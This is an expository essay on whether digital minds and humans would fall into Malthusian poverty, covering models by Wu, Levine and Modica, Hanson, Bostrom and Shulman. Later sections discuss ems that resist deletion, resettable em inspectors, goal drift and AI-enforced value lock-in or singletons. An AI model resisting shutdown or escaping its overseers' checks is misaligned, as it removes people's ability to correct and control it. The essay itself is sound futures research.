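Wu argues that even if incomes did stagnate, Malthus's mechanism can't be the whole reason. Suppose people consume only bread and flowers. Bread lets them raise more children, while flowers make life better without affecting how many children survive. If people learn to produce more bread, the population grows until each person has as much bread as before. But if they learn to produce more flowers, the population doesn't grow, so everyone has more flowers.

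In Wu's model, the level of well-being at which the population stops growing is

$$U = \bar{x}\left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{\beta}\left(\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the amount of bread per person that keeps the population steady, $A$ is the productivity of bread-making, $B$ is the productivity of flower-growing, and $\beta$ is the share of resources that people devote to flowers. Since $\bar{x}$ is fixed, technology affects well-being only through the ratio $B/A$. If people devote half of their resources to flowers, and productivity grows 0.05 percentage points a year faster in flower-growing than in bread-making, people become about twelve times better off in 10,000 years while remaining in a Malthusian equilibrium.

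Some evidence suggests that the distinction between subsistence goods and other goods matters. In the late 18th century, a labourer's daily wage bought seven kilograms of grain in both Vienna and southern England. But in silver, a better guide to what he could buy besides grain, the English wage was 8.3 grams and the Viennese wage was 3. Wu also found in English records from the three centuries before 1800 that population growth depended on how affordable barley and oats were, and hardly at all on how affordable anything else was. Barley and oats were the food of the poor and made up about a tenth of the economy, so improvements in the rest could have made people steadily better off.

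Manufacturers could keep their methods secret and divide up their work more finely than farmers could, so one would expect luxury production to have improved faster than food production. It has done so since the Industrial Revolution, during which time the world's population has grown about sixfold and its output about 150-fold. But for thousands of years before that, the two seem to have improved at nearly the same rate, which Wu attributes to migration.

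Better ways of producing food spread more easily than better ways of producing luxuries. Suppose one village among many discovers a better way to grow flowers. People from other villages move there for the better life until crowding makes it no better than anywhere else. The villagers now have more flowers but less bread, so more of them die than are born, and newcomers take their places. The newcomers bring their old skills and tastes, which dilutes the village's flower culture. If a village gets better at making bread instead, it has people to spare, who take the improved method with them when they move out.

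Wu works out how much of this bias it takes to hold living standards down. Let $g$ be the rate at which flower-growing tends to outpace bread-making, $\delta$ the sensitivity of population growth to the supply of bread, and $\sigma$ the size of the random yearly changes that make villages differ. In a version with two villages, living standards rise in the long run only if

$$g > 0.39\,(\beta\delta)^{1/3}\,\sigma^{4/3}$$

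With Wu's illustrative values ($\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.02$), the threshold is 0.078 per cent a year. The rate of 0.05 per cent is below this threshold, so migration would have cancelled the whole gain that would otherwise have made people twelve times better off.

This calculation assumes that immigrants' methods displace local ones even when the local ones are better. That is plausible after a barbarian invasion; Roman cement, for example, was lost for centuries. But Wu admits that the assumption exaggerates the effect of peaceful migration, so he also simulated 100 regions in which people copied only methods better than their own. Across a wide range of settings, living standards still didn't rise.

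The direct evidence covers less than Wu's theory does. In Northern Europe between 1600 and 1650, deaths in towns exceeded births by 0.33 per cent of the urban population a year, yet the towns grew by 0.32 per cent a year because of migrants from the countryside. In 1881, most industrial counties of England and Wales had more residents than natives, while most agricultural counties had fewer. Both facts fit the theory, but crowded towns also spread disease, so deaths there might have exceeded births even without any luxuries. Over thousands of years, the theory depends heavily on migration between distant regions, and Wu says that data on this hardly exist.

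People want flowers partly because flowers win mates, so someone who spends on them may leave more descendants even though the group as a whole doesn't grow. If people wanted only the things that make the group grow, Wu's model would reduce to Malthus's. Digital minds that reproduce by copying are closer to that case, because they can spend their flower money on more copies. Only flowers that use almost no resources would escape this competition with copying. The virtual mansions Alexander described might improve forever without slowing anyone's copying, but an hour of leisure uses an hour of hardware time.

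### Whether high fertility spreads

Hanson's answer to falling birth rates is that some groups haven't followed the trend. He names the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons, and expects such groups to outgrow any economy in the end. Whether they can do so depends on how many children they have and how many of those children grow up to live as their parents did. If couples have $n$ children and a fraction $r$ of them stay, the group's size changes each generation by the factor

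$$\frac{nr}{2}$$

If couples have nine children each, as among the Hutterites Bostrom mentions, the group grows as long as more than 22 per cent of the children stay in it. If they have six, more than a third must stay for the group to grow.

People leaving can slow a group's growth a great deal without stopping it. A hypothetical group of 400,000 people with six children per couple would reach eight billion in about 11 generations if 85 per cent of the children stayed, and in about 24 generations, or roughly 700 years, if only half did. Both periods are very short on the timescale of Hanson's argument, though long in politics. The Quiverfull movement would fail only because it needs to keep a quarter of its children, and past experience suggests it would keep a fifth.

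Commenters under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* disagreed about whether such groups can sustain a norm of having many children. One cited the Amish, whose numbers have grown exponentially for decades. Most Amish children stay, although they see something of modern life before deciding. Those most tempted by it leave, so each generation should be harder to tempt than the last. Another commenter replied that a small sect's success is little evidence that a large one would succeed, since members who live far apart have less influence over each other. He added that no large population had kept up such a norm, and that people who have many children give up a good deal of comfort and status.

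If the share who stay falls as the group grows, the group stops growing once that share reaches $2/n$. It could then supply people to the rest of society indefinitely, much as Wu's countryside supplied the towns. Nobody can check this against the Amish until their population is much larger.

Data on ordinary families show that people from larger families tend to have more children themselves, but the link is weak. The first researchers to measure it, in the late 19th century, studied the British upper classes and found correlations of 0.04 to 0.21 between the fertility of mothers and daughters, according to *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*. Even at 0.21, a mother's number of children accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation among daughters. *Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist,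 2014) describes the link as substantial and growing over time. In France, though, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s, after allowing for social and economic factors.

A weak link can still matter over several generations. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added inheritance to the United Nations' population forecasts. They used the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change:

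$$R = h^2 S$$

$R$ is the change in the average from one generation to the next. $S$ is the difference between the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, and the average of their whole generation. $h^2$ is heritability, the fraction of that difference passed on to the children.

Suppose that half of all women have one child and half have three, so the average is two. Three quarters of all children then come from the larger families, and the average child's mother has 2.5 children. $S$ is therefore 0.5. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation averages 2.15 children.

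According to Hanson's summary in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Collins and Page also use a heritability of 0.3, with generations of 30 years. In their model, fertility starts to rise again around 2060 and reaches 2.21 children per woman by 2100, compared with 1.82 if nothing is inherited. That would be enough to turn a shrinking population into a growing one. But the calculation assumes that birth rates would otherwise stop falling near replacement level. Other papers that Hanson cites project much larger falls, in which case inheritance would have to raise fertility far more to reverse the decline. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* also cautions that Collins and Page's paper relies on strong assumptions, and treats it as showing that a rebound is plausible.

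History gives another reason not to assume that the link between generations always pushes birth rates up. The economist Vogl argues that this link first speeds up a fall in birth rates and then slows it. Parents with more skills had more children than others before birth rates began to fall, and fewer afterwards. Vogl quotes Theodore Bergstrom's 1995 remark about the "disquieting possibility" that the West's low birth rates are not an equilibrium.

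*The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, by Kolk and colleagues, models what it would take for low fertility to last. In the starting population, 80 per cent have an inherited preference for small families, and people can also imitate the low fertility of those around them. When children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, large families always take over in the end. Low fertility can last only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing at a high rate. Each new one draws in some people from large families, until only those it doesn't attract are left.

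Copied minds would inherit far more than human children do. In the example above, a heritability of 1 would raise the average from 2 to 2.5 in one generation. The low correlations in humans therefore give little reason to expect digital minds to stop multiplying. Persuasion could still change a copy after it starts running, so a steady supply of new fashions might have some effect. But they would have to appear much faster to keep up with a population that doubles in a day.

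### When the society with the most to spare wins

Levine and Modica think Malthus overlooked war. They argue that a population that has grown to subsistence is easy to conquer. In their example, a crowded society of farmers on the edge of starvation lives next to a smaller, richer society where only people with property may marry. If the richer society attacks, the farmers can't spare any time from their fields to fight.

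Their model consists of many identical plots of land. The people on each plot decide how much to produce, how many children to have and whom to ally with, and they settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by changing their behaviour alone. Plots with compatible customs form societies. Occasionally, outsiders disrupt a plot's customs until it settles into some equilibrium again. A society's power to disrupt others and to resist disruption depends on its *free resources*, the output left after covering subsistence, the incentives people need to work, and the claims of elites and others.

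No arrangement in this world lasts forever, because a run of bad luck can overturn any of them, so the question is where the world spends most of its time. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small number measuring how often unlikely accidents happen. A state is *stochastically stable* if the long-run share of time the world spends in it doesn't vanish as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.

Suppose there are only two states, and the chance of leaving is about $\varepsilon^3$ per period in state A and $\varepsilon^2$ in state B. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, A typically lasts a million periods and B ten thousand, so the world is in A about 99 per cent of the time. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, that share approaches 100 per cent, so only A is stochastically stable, even though the world still leaves it repeatedly.

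Levine and Modica prove that, when there are enough plots of land, a single society controls all of them in every stochastically stable state. It is the expansionist society whose weakest plots have the most free resources. Rich societies that keep to themselves don't last, however strong they are, because they don't win back the land they lose.

For population, this means that a society does best neither with as many people as it can feed nor with the highest income per head. If $z$ people produce $\alpha Y(z)$ and each needs $B$ to survive, where $\alpha$ is the level of technology, free resources are

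$$\alpha Y(z) - Bz$$

These are greatest when one more person would add exactly $B$ to output. The following table uses invented numbers, with total output equal to 100 times the square root of the population and a subsistence cost of 1.

| Population | Total output | Output per head | Free resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 900 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 2 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 0 |

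The society of 2,500 has the most resources for fighting, and its output per head is twice the subsistence level. In this example, better technology would increase the population but leave output per head unchanged. If the output added by each extra person falls toward zero faster as land gets crowded, better technology eventually raises output per head as well.

Higher output doesn't mean anyone lives better. In another of Levine and Modica's examples, families choose whether to take their surplus as jewellery or as swords. They would all prefer jewellery, but the society that lasts is the one that shuns anyone who chooses it. The typical member of such a society might consume little more than a Malthusian farmer does. Wu regards this as a special case of his own theory, since in both, competition between groups takes away what individuals enjoy.

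The result depends on strong assumptions. A society's strength has to be a single number. Everybody must be able to see whether a neighbour has broken the rules on family size and to shun him without losing anything themselves, and being shunned must hurt him more than breaking the rules could benefit him. A tiny group of invaders must have a negligible chance of success until it has established itself. Levine and Modica support these assumptions with historical examples, but they don't estimate how many years a winning society would last. They also didn't write about digital minds, which, unlike farmers, can be paused. A society of 10,000 ems at subsistence could pause three quarters of them when an enemy approached, which would immediately maximise its free resources. If its ems accepted this or had no choice, the society could be Malthusian in peacetime and still be strong in war.

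### Wei Dai's alternatives when minds can be copied

Wei Dai wrote *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* in 2009 in reply to Hanson, who answered him in the discussion below it. One of the six scenarios on the original list is a world government that limits births, which Hanson's argument already allows as an exception. Wei Dai was thinking mainly of biological humans, and said in the discussion of one scenario that he was leaving uploads aside. Most of the other five scenarios are less plausible for digital minds, because digital minds can be copied.

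The ability to copy digital minds most weakens "selfish memes" as a limit on population growth. These are ideas that spread by getting people to spend time and money on them instead of on children. Hanson objected that raising children can itself be a good way to spread an idea. Wei Dai answered that new ideas would keep arising that diverted people from having children, which is close to what Kolk and colleagues later found necessary for low fertility to last. Other commenters suggested entertainment absorbing enough to keep people from having children, or contraception that stays on until someone decides to turn it off. All of these work because raising a child takes years of effort. Copying a mind avoids that effort, and an employer who wants more workers can order many copies of a single mind that isn't distracted.

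Disasters would also have to become much more frequent. Disease or war can keep incomes above subsistence by killing people as fast as they multiply. Disasters must kill half of a population every 25 years if it would otherwise double in that time. If digital minds would otherwise double every day, disasters would have to destroy half of them daily, and the victims must have no backups. One commenter noted that this scenario keeps the worst part of Malthus's theory, since much of the population doesn't survive.

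"Strong security" holds up better. If defence is much easier than attack, a nation or even a family can limit its own numbers and keep everyone else out. Hanson agreed that such nations might have high median incomes, but pointed out that the world median could still be low. Wei Dai replied that it would be high if something also led most nations to limit their populations. Most might want to, because the fall in income that Hanson predicts is far larger than the one in the Great Depression. In the same discussion, he put the world's median income at five to ten times subsistence, and one commenter thought the prospect of such a fall would be enough to start wars of extermination. But even if most nations limited their populations, a single nation that allowed free copying could soon contain most of the world's minds, if it had the hardware. The comfortable nations would survive as a minority,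 which would preserve much of what people value but wouldn't raise the median.

Wei Dai argued that a nation becomes weak if it spends too much on raising people and too little on machines, so competition should favour nations that limit their populations. Hanson told him to learn more growth theory, and Wei Dai then restated the argument in terms of military power, which brought it close to the model that Levine and Modica published three years later. The argument doesn't carry over easily to ems, because an em is a worker who runs on a machine. A nation looking for the best mix would add ems until another one earned no more than its hardware could earn in some other use, at which point wages would equal running costs. Owners of the hardware could still be rich. In a variant credited to Carl Shulman in the discussion, specialised machines without feelings do most of the work, and there might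 be only a few conscious minds, all of them wealthy, or none.

Unlimited growth requires new physics. One commenter proposed sending surplus people into newly created universes. Hanson replied that being able to make a universe doesn't mean being able to move $10^{70}$ creatures into it, and that those creatures could live at subsistence there too. He conceded that the proposal would work if each new person could make their own universe, but called this a much stronger assumption.

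Some commenters suggested that minds might merge, making it unclear what counts as one person. Hanson thought this would change nothing, since very poor people are still very poor however one groups them. His critics answered that a mind with a billion bodies might grow without reproducing, and that nobody considers a human being poor because each of his cells has very little. Competition between a few huge minds might also be less intense than competition between billions of small ones. The question matters for digital minds because a thousand copies of one em that share their income could reasonably call themselves a single, fairly rich person. Whether they would be right depends on whether each copy has its own experiences. If each does, there are a thousand lives at subsistence.

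## Whether selection among digital minds could be stopped

Selection changes a population only if minds differ in traits that their copies inherit and those differences affect how many copies they leave. A society of digital minds could try to remove either condition. It could keep new kinds of mind from appearing, or arrange its laws so that the kinds it values reproduce at least as well as the rest. The minds would then stop changing, though their wages might stay at subsistence.

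### Copying without errors

Computers already copy files with very few mistakes, and a society that worried about mistakes could make them much rarer. One tool is a checksum, a short number that a program computes from a file's contents. If the same program gets a different number from a copy, the copy is damaged. A good checksum of 256 binary digits can take about $10^{77}$ values, so a damaged copy has about one chance in $10^{77}$ of passing. Even among a trillion trillion damaged copies, almost certainly none would pass.

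A checksum reveals damage but doesn't repair it. For that, a computer can store several copies and take a majority vote on each bit. Suppose that each of three copies has a given bit wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong only if at least two copies do, which has probability

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

If $p$ is one in a million, this is three in a trillion. The next table assumes, for illustration, that a mind fills $10^{15}$ bits, that each stored bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping on any day, and that the computer compares the copies of each bit daily and corrects any that differ from the majority.

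| Copies stored | Chance that a bit goes wrong in a day | Average time until the mind has a wrong bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-9}$ | A tenth of a second |
| 3 | $3 \times 10^{-18}$ | 11 months |
| 5 | $10^{-26}$ | 270 million years |
| 7 | $3.5 \times 10^{-35}$ | $8 \times 10^{16}$ years |

These figures depend heavily on the copies failing independently. If a bug in the voting program has a one-in-a-million chance each day of corrupting every copy at once, the mind lasts about 2,700 years on average, whether there are five copies or fifty.

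Storing seven copies of a mind also costs money, and subsistence workers have none to spare. But most random errors would presumably make a mind worse at its job, so even minds that didn't care about preserving their values would pay for some error correction.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that near-perfect copying would leave evolution very little to work on. He was answering Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue for as long as competitors with limited resources could pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky asks how much selection there would be, and turns to an equation named after the geneticist George Price:

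$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is some trait, $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and $w$ is a mind's relative fitness, the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. The covariance measures how much the trait and fitness vary together. Suppose half of all minds spend 10 per cent of their time at play and leave 0.99 copies each, while the other half spend 8 per cent and leave 1.01. Average time at play falls by 0.01 percentage points per generation. If careful copying reduced the differences in play to a thousandth of their size, the differences in fitness would shrink by the same factor, and the average would fall a million times more slowly.

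Yudkowsky's main example is a self-copying machine of molecular size. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had suggested encrypting the building instructions of such machines so that changing one bit would scramble all the rest. A mutant would then almost certainly not work. Faults outside the instructions could still spread, for instance if a faulty robot arm built other arms with the same fault, but Yudkowsky expects them to have little effect. He imagines a fault that cuts the time a machine needs to copy itself from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. It would take more than a billion generations to spread from one machine in a million to half of them.

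He adds that selection needs frequent births. Machines that had consumed the whole Earth would have nothing left to build with, so hardly any new ones would appear before the Sun died. Digital minds in a competitive economy don't have this second protection, because employers would keep deleting some and copying others. Whether selection among them could be stopped therefore depends almost entirely on how much they vary.

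### Variation that copying doesn't cause

Perfect copying does not remove differences that exist at the start. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, distinguishes "units of evolution", which vary, from "units of selection", which copy themselves exactly. Exact copiers still compete, so if a thousand types of em copied themselves without error, the fittest type would displace the other 999 before the population stopped changing.

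A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's post describes a self-copying machine with a circuit that stops the copying. If that circuit failed in one machine and its offspring, they could overrun everything in a single step of selection, without evolving anything complicated.

Bostrom thinks some people alive today would gladly become ems, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them multiply. The competition would therefore begin with such people already in it. Stopping selection would require them to disappear from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way for that to happen.

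Learning, enhancement and recombined modules would keep producing new variants. A mind might acquire a single-minded drive to multiply that nobody could have detected when it started running. To rule this out, a society might have to ban experiments with new abilities and forbid any change in how it was organised, and Bostrom finds such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself. He would use prevention only as a supplement, where a particular danger is clear and easy to avoid. He suggests, for example, a safety pact in which a mind that wants to alter itself first makes a copy and gives the copy the power to undo the alteration within a set time.

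Deliberate design is probably a bigger source of variation than accidents. In a mailing-list thread called *Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, one participant replied that future minds will design their descendants instead of waiting for mutations, and that breeders have changed animals astonishingly within six to twelve generations. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because someone who edits a mind on purpose can compute a new checksum, and the seven copies will then preserve the edited version just as accurately.

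### Groups of copies that act as one

An employer could limit the changes that come from learning by not letting any em run for long. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines ems that work for a limited time, then accept deletion and are replaced by fresh copies of the same saved state. Before relying on that state, its owners could test it at length, stage situations to see how it behaves, and inspect the software directly. Shulman calls a group of related ems a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

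Some people might agree to this. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a machine that destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought she dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even an em who cared only about her own descendants would have a reason to make them care about each other. If A copies herself into B and C and values them equally, her wishes are best served if B and C value each other equally.

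Shulman expects competition to favour such groups. They could replace every tired worker with a rested copy, as Alexander describes. They could also try thousands of ways of teaching the same em, keep the copies that learned most and delete the rest. Ems that wanted to go on existing would refuse such treatment, produce less and be outbid for hardware.

A superorganism could also limit how many copies it makes of itself, which separate ems would find hard to agree to do. In the hypothetical market for em lawyers, free copying continues until there are 100,000 ems, each earning only the $10,000 a year it costs to run. If one group supplied all the lawyers, it would make the most profit by stopping at 25,000. Each would earn $20,000 a year, leaving the group $250 million a year after running costs. Shulman expects groups to spend such profits on research into better ems, among other things.

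However, resetting members stops drift only within a group. Rival groups would still compete, and Shulman thinks any that fell behind could drop below subsistence. The groups would be under pressure to adopt edits that raised output at some risk of insanity or altered values. A group also has to replace its saved state to keep anything its members have learned, and each new state may contain an unnoticed change.

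A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* suggested that Shulman's argument fails if a large mind's values can't easily be separated from its other parts. This is less of a problem for resetting, which restores the whole mind at once, than for updating a mind's skills while keeping its values. Another comment was that a large organisation can tolerate some drift if the rebels stay few and weak. That seems right as long as the rebels don't multiply faster than everyone else.

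### Making valued minds fit

Bostrom puts more hope in changing which minds selection favours. He would tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents (conscious minds that do some things for their own sake). He thinks an outright ban on outsourcing would be too wasteful, because he assumes outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many tasks.

Suppose a stripped-down em costs $9,000 a year to run and a eudaemonic em that does the same work costs $10,000. The government taxes every stripped em $600 a year and divides the money equally among the eudaemonic ems. When 40 per cent of ems are stripped, each eudaemonic em receives $400, so both kinds cost $9,600. If stripped ems became more common, the subsidy per eudaemonic em would rise and their share of the population would recover. The tax and subsidy therefore hold the population at 40 per cent stripped for as long as the policy lasts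 and the costs don't change. Bostrom doesn't mind that some stripped minds survive, since he thinks many would be harmless and some very useful.

Bostrom doubts that voluntary payments from those who value eudaemonic minds would be enough to preserve them. Powerful rivals might rob the eudaemonic agents, openly or by influencing legislation. The agents' descendants might come to want other things. And a million people might all want eudaemonic minds to exist in the distant future, yet each might spend the money on something else, knowing that one contribution would make no noticeable difference.

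The tax also makes labour more expensive. In the example, an em costs $9,600 in the country with the tax and $9,000 in a country without one. Bostrom argues that selection would then operate between countries. Countries that aimed only at output would outgrow those that protected eudaemonic minds, until the protective countries gave up their policies or lost their influence. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no external competitors. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced.

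Bostrom considers one other way eudaemonic agents might survive. If they fought their rivals over resources, the war would probably not divide neatly into two camps, because both sides would look for allies wherever they could find them. Advanced minds might be able to bind themselves to an alliance permanently, for instance by letting their allies scan their minds and control their motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then join the eventual winners in return for lasting protection, provided they had something to offer while the outcome was still in doubt. Bostrom regards this as a risky and roundabout way to reach a singleton, since a permanent alliance that had beaten everyone else would be a kind of singleton.

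Shulman suggests how mistrustful powers might build a singleton without a war. Each would contribute copies of its own ems to joint teams that would inspect every country for treaty violations. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and their employers would regularly return them to a saved state so that they couldn't carry secrets home. A government could appoint as many police ems as it had citizens. Shulman notes that the same methods could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, and Bostrom warns that a singleton might make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

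A singleton would also decide whether digital minds stayed poor. If it limited the number of em lawyers to 1,000, their wage in the invented example would stay at $100,000, and there would be no Malthusian equilibrium. If it instead allowed unlimited copying, but only exact copies of approved minds, the wage would fall to $10,000 and stay there, in a lasting Malthusian equilibrium. Because the minds would not change, this rule would prevent the loss of human traits that Bostrom and Alexander fear, but it would keep everyone at subsistence.

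### Holding values in place for millions of years

Rules like these protect minds only while the rulers want to enforce them. Human institutions change partly because leaders die and their successors disagree with them, and partly because written instructions never capture everything their authors meant. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do almost all human work more cheaply or better than people) might remove both causes. These systems need not age or die. Error correction might preserve their values in full detail, and if their goals drifted, someone could restore them to an earlier state.

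A government could therefore preserve a whole mind and consult it about every new situation, instead of interpreting a constitution. If similar minds did all its work, the government would not depend on recruits with their own aims. It could test these minds on staged dilemmas, compare long-running minds with fresh copies, and keep all of them away from questions on which they behaved unpredictably. If loyal minds greatly outnumbered everyone else, the government could watch possible rivals closely enough to stop them from arming.

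Natural disasters might not be much of a threat to a dominant institution either. Asteroid impacts and giant eruptions endanger civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for a few years. Machines with another source of energy could keep running, and backups on other planets could survive the loss of Earth. On this reasoning, the institution could keep its values for millions of years and perhaps trillions, unless it met stronger aliens or ran out of usable energy.

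The argument shows at most that lock-in (holding some values or institutions in place for a very long time) is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. It also depends on people learning to give AI systems the goals they intend, which no one can yet do reliably.

In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik leans towards thinking that lasting goal preservation is hard. If one program ran the world and kept its goals in a clearly marked file, others could protect that file. But brains and economies have no such file. Their behaviour results from many parts whose relative strength keeps changing, so there may be no single thing to preserve. Digital minds might even drift faster than humans do, because engineers could edit their goals and redesign the minds themselves in ways that biological brains don't allow.

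Self-improvement adds another difficulty. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI that modifies itself a billion times is bound to go wrong unless it proves each change correct, because every unproven change carries its own risk. If each change had a one in a billion chance of failure, the AI's goals would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes. A 99 per cent chance would require a risk of about one in a hundred billion per change. Tomasik suspects that systems able to learn without limit are also the hardest to prove anything about.

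He grants that a mind has a strong reason to protect its goals. A mind that loves books, for example, wouldn't want to become one that burns them. He compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course, where a ball that rolls around long enough may fall in and stay there until something knocks it out. Over unlimited time, even a very rare shock would come. But he expects values to change so much before any become fixed that whatever finally lasts would seem almost completely alien to us. This gives more reason to doubt that present human values will be preserved than to doubt that any values will.

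A society's values could change even if each mind's goals were perfectly fixed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that the mix of values might stabilize once machines shared their owners' values and most income came from investments, since someone with a given share of the world's wealth could then keep that share. Tomasik objects that some investors will do better than others, and that wars and political coalitions take wealth from particular groups, not at random. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, likewise expects competition to shift the balance of values even among AI systems that store their values in small, protected modules.

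A locked-in system may also contain an undetected flaw. For example, a civilisation might have fixed its goal as arranging matter to produce as much pleasure as possible. One of its minds could then find an argument that a different arrangement would be twice as efficient. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a weakness in reasoning that all the civilisation's minds share, so they all check it and approve. The civilisation then converts its resources into something that feels no pleasure at all, even though every file is still intact. A million identical reviewers can make the same mistake, just as one bug can corrupt all seven stored copies.

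The civilisation could protect itself by being extremely conservative, for example by giving most of its minds narrow jobs and forbidding anything resembling philosophy. But if it had already fixed on a bad arrangement, it would have forbidden the only kind of thinking that could reveal this. Keeping reviewers who think in different ways would be safer, but it would also preserve some of the variation that lock-in is meant to remove.

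### Whether it takes a world government

In what Assadi calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but the same land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Nobody decided that humanity should switch to farming, and nobody in the Stone Age could have coordinated to prevent it.

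He names three conditions, any one of which might prevent an evolutionary future. A world government might ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Separate powers might coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence might become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore competition and live as it liked.

The last condition weakens Bostrom's claim that only a singleton can control evolution. In the tax example, the country with more expensive labour falls behind its rival, but it disappears only if the rival can take its hardware or cut off something it needs. If the country can defend itself with few resources, it can keep its eudaemonic minds indefinitely on a shrinking share of the world economy. Bostrom would still count the rest of the universe as a loss.

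Assadi uses the conditions to set a minimum for how worried one should be. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without all three, then its probability is at least the chance that none of them comes about:

$$P \ge (1-g)(1-c)(1-d)$$

Here $g$ is the probability of a world government, $c$ the probability of strong coordination if there is no such government, and $d$ the probability of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. If each is 50 per cent, the minimum is 12.5 per cent. For the minimum to fall below 1 per cent with three equal probabilities, each must be nearly 80 per cent. Assadi gives no estimate of his own, and the result is only as reliable as the guesses put into the formula. The formula is mainly useful for showing how confident someone must be to dismiss the danger.

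Any of the conditions might also arrive too late. Assadi notes that competition can change what decision-makers value, so by the time someone gains control of the future, selection may already have shaped the values that guide their choice. Digital minds that multiply in days could change a good deal while governments negotiated. Shulman shares this concern and suggests choosing and testing the first ems carefully so that any singleton they form inherits more human values.

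Assadi warns that modern societies may be able to ignore some competitive pressures because technology changes quickly. He mentions that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though it is generally safer and relaxing the rules might make them richer. A practice that gives an advantage today may be useless in fifty years, before it has had time to spread everywhere. If technology stopped changing, selection could act on the same practices until the advantageous ones had spread everywhere.

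### The race for unclaimed stars

Space makes both coordination and defence harder to judge. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, models colonists who send out "seeds", each of which grows into a colony around a star and launches more seeds towards stars further out. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, Hanson argues, only the colonists who sustain the highest average speed will eventually remain near the front. A type that was 0.1 per cent faster than its rivals would be 100 light-years ahead after travelling 100,000 light-years, about the width of our galaxy. It would reach every new star first, and a colony that stopped to do anything except launch seeds would fall behind.

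Hanson thought the model might explain why we see one inhabited planet in a large, quiet region full of unused resources. In a mailing-list exchange with Wei Dai that year, he suggested that a wave of colonists may have passed through here without staying long. Wei Dai asked whether regions that coordinated internally might confine the race to their borders. Hanson doubted that their interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out.

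Hanson was also pessimistic about policing. Any effective property rights would slow colonisation, which would give colonists a reason to slip ahead of the permitted frontier. He wrote that the resources needed to catch them rise roughly exponentially with how far ahead they are. Laws would therefore have to work before the colonists left. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could wait to settle space until it could build colonists who wanted to obey its basic laws and would build the same desire into their descendants, with stricter checks as technology improved.

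*Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that Hanson's result depends on short journeys, which give selection many generations to act. Crossing the galaxy ten light-years at a time would take 10,000 generations, while a civilisation that sent probes straight to distant galaxies would need only a few. Hanson wrote in another message that it isn't clear how much such colonists would mutate. But a few generations could be enough if some colonists cared only about speed at the start, since selection would only have to sort the types already there. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he wrote that the colonists' character would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

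### Values that can't make a deal

*Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides such races into two kinds that people often confuse. In the first, every competitor would prefer a slower race. For example, if they all want to build something with the galaxies they reach, they all lose by burning most of the matter along the way. They therefore share an interest in an agreement to slow down, though it may be hard to enforce. The second kind is a conflict in which someone likes the outcome. Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does too little to separate the two.

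His example of such a conflict is a race against "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A mutual agreement to slow down can't offer it a better outcome, because it wants to burn the resources. Coordination among everyone else would help only if they used it to prevent locusts from arising or to contain them by force.

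People who hope that good values can survive free competition often rely on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, agents with good values can gain resources by copying their rivals' methods, and differ only in how they finally use those resources. Blume and Easley's market theorem gives a similar result for traders, since a patient trader with accurate beliefs survives as well as anyone, even if they spend their money on poetry. Human values could then last even if human workers could not compete, because efficient machines might earn money for owners to spend on things they care about.

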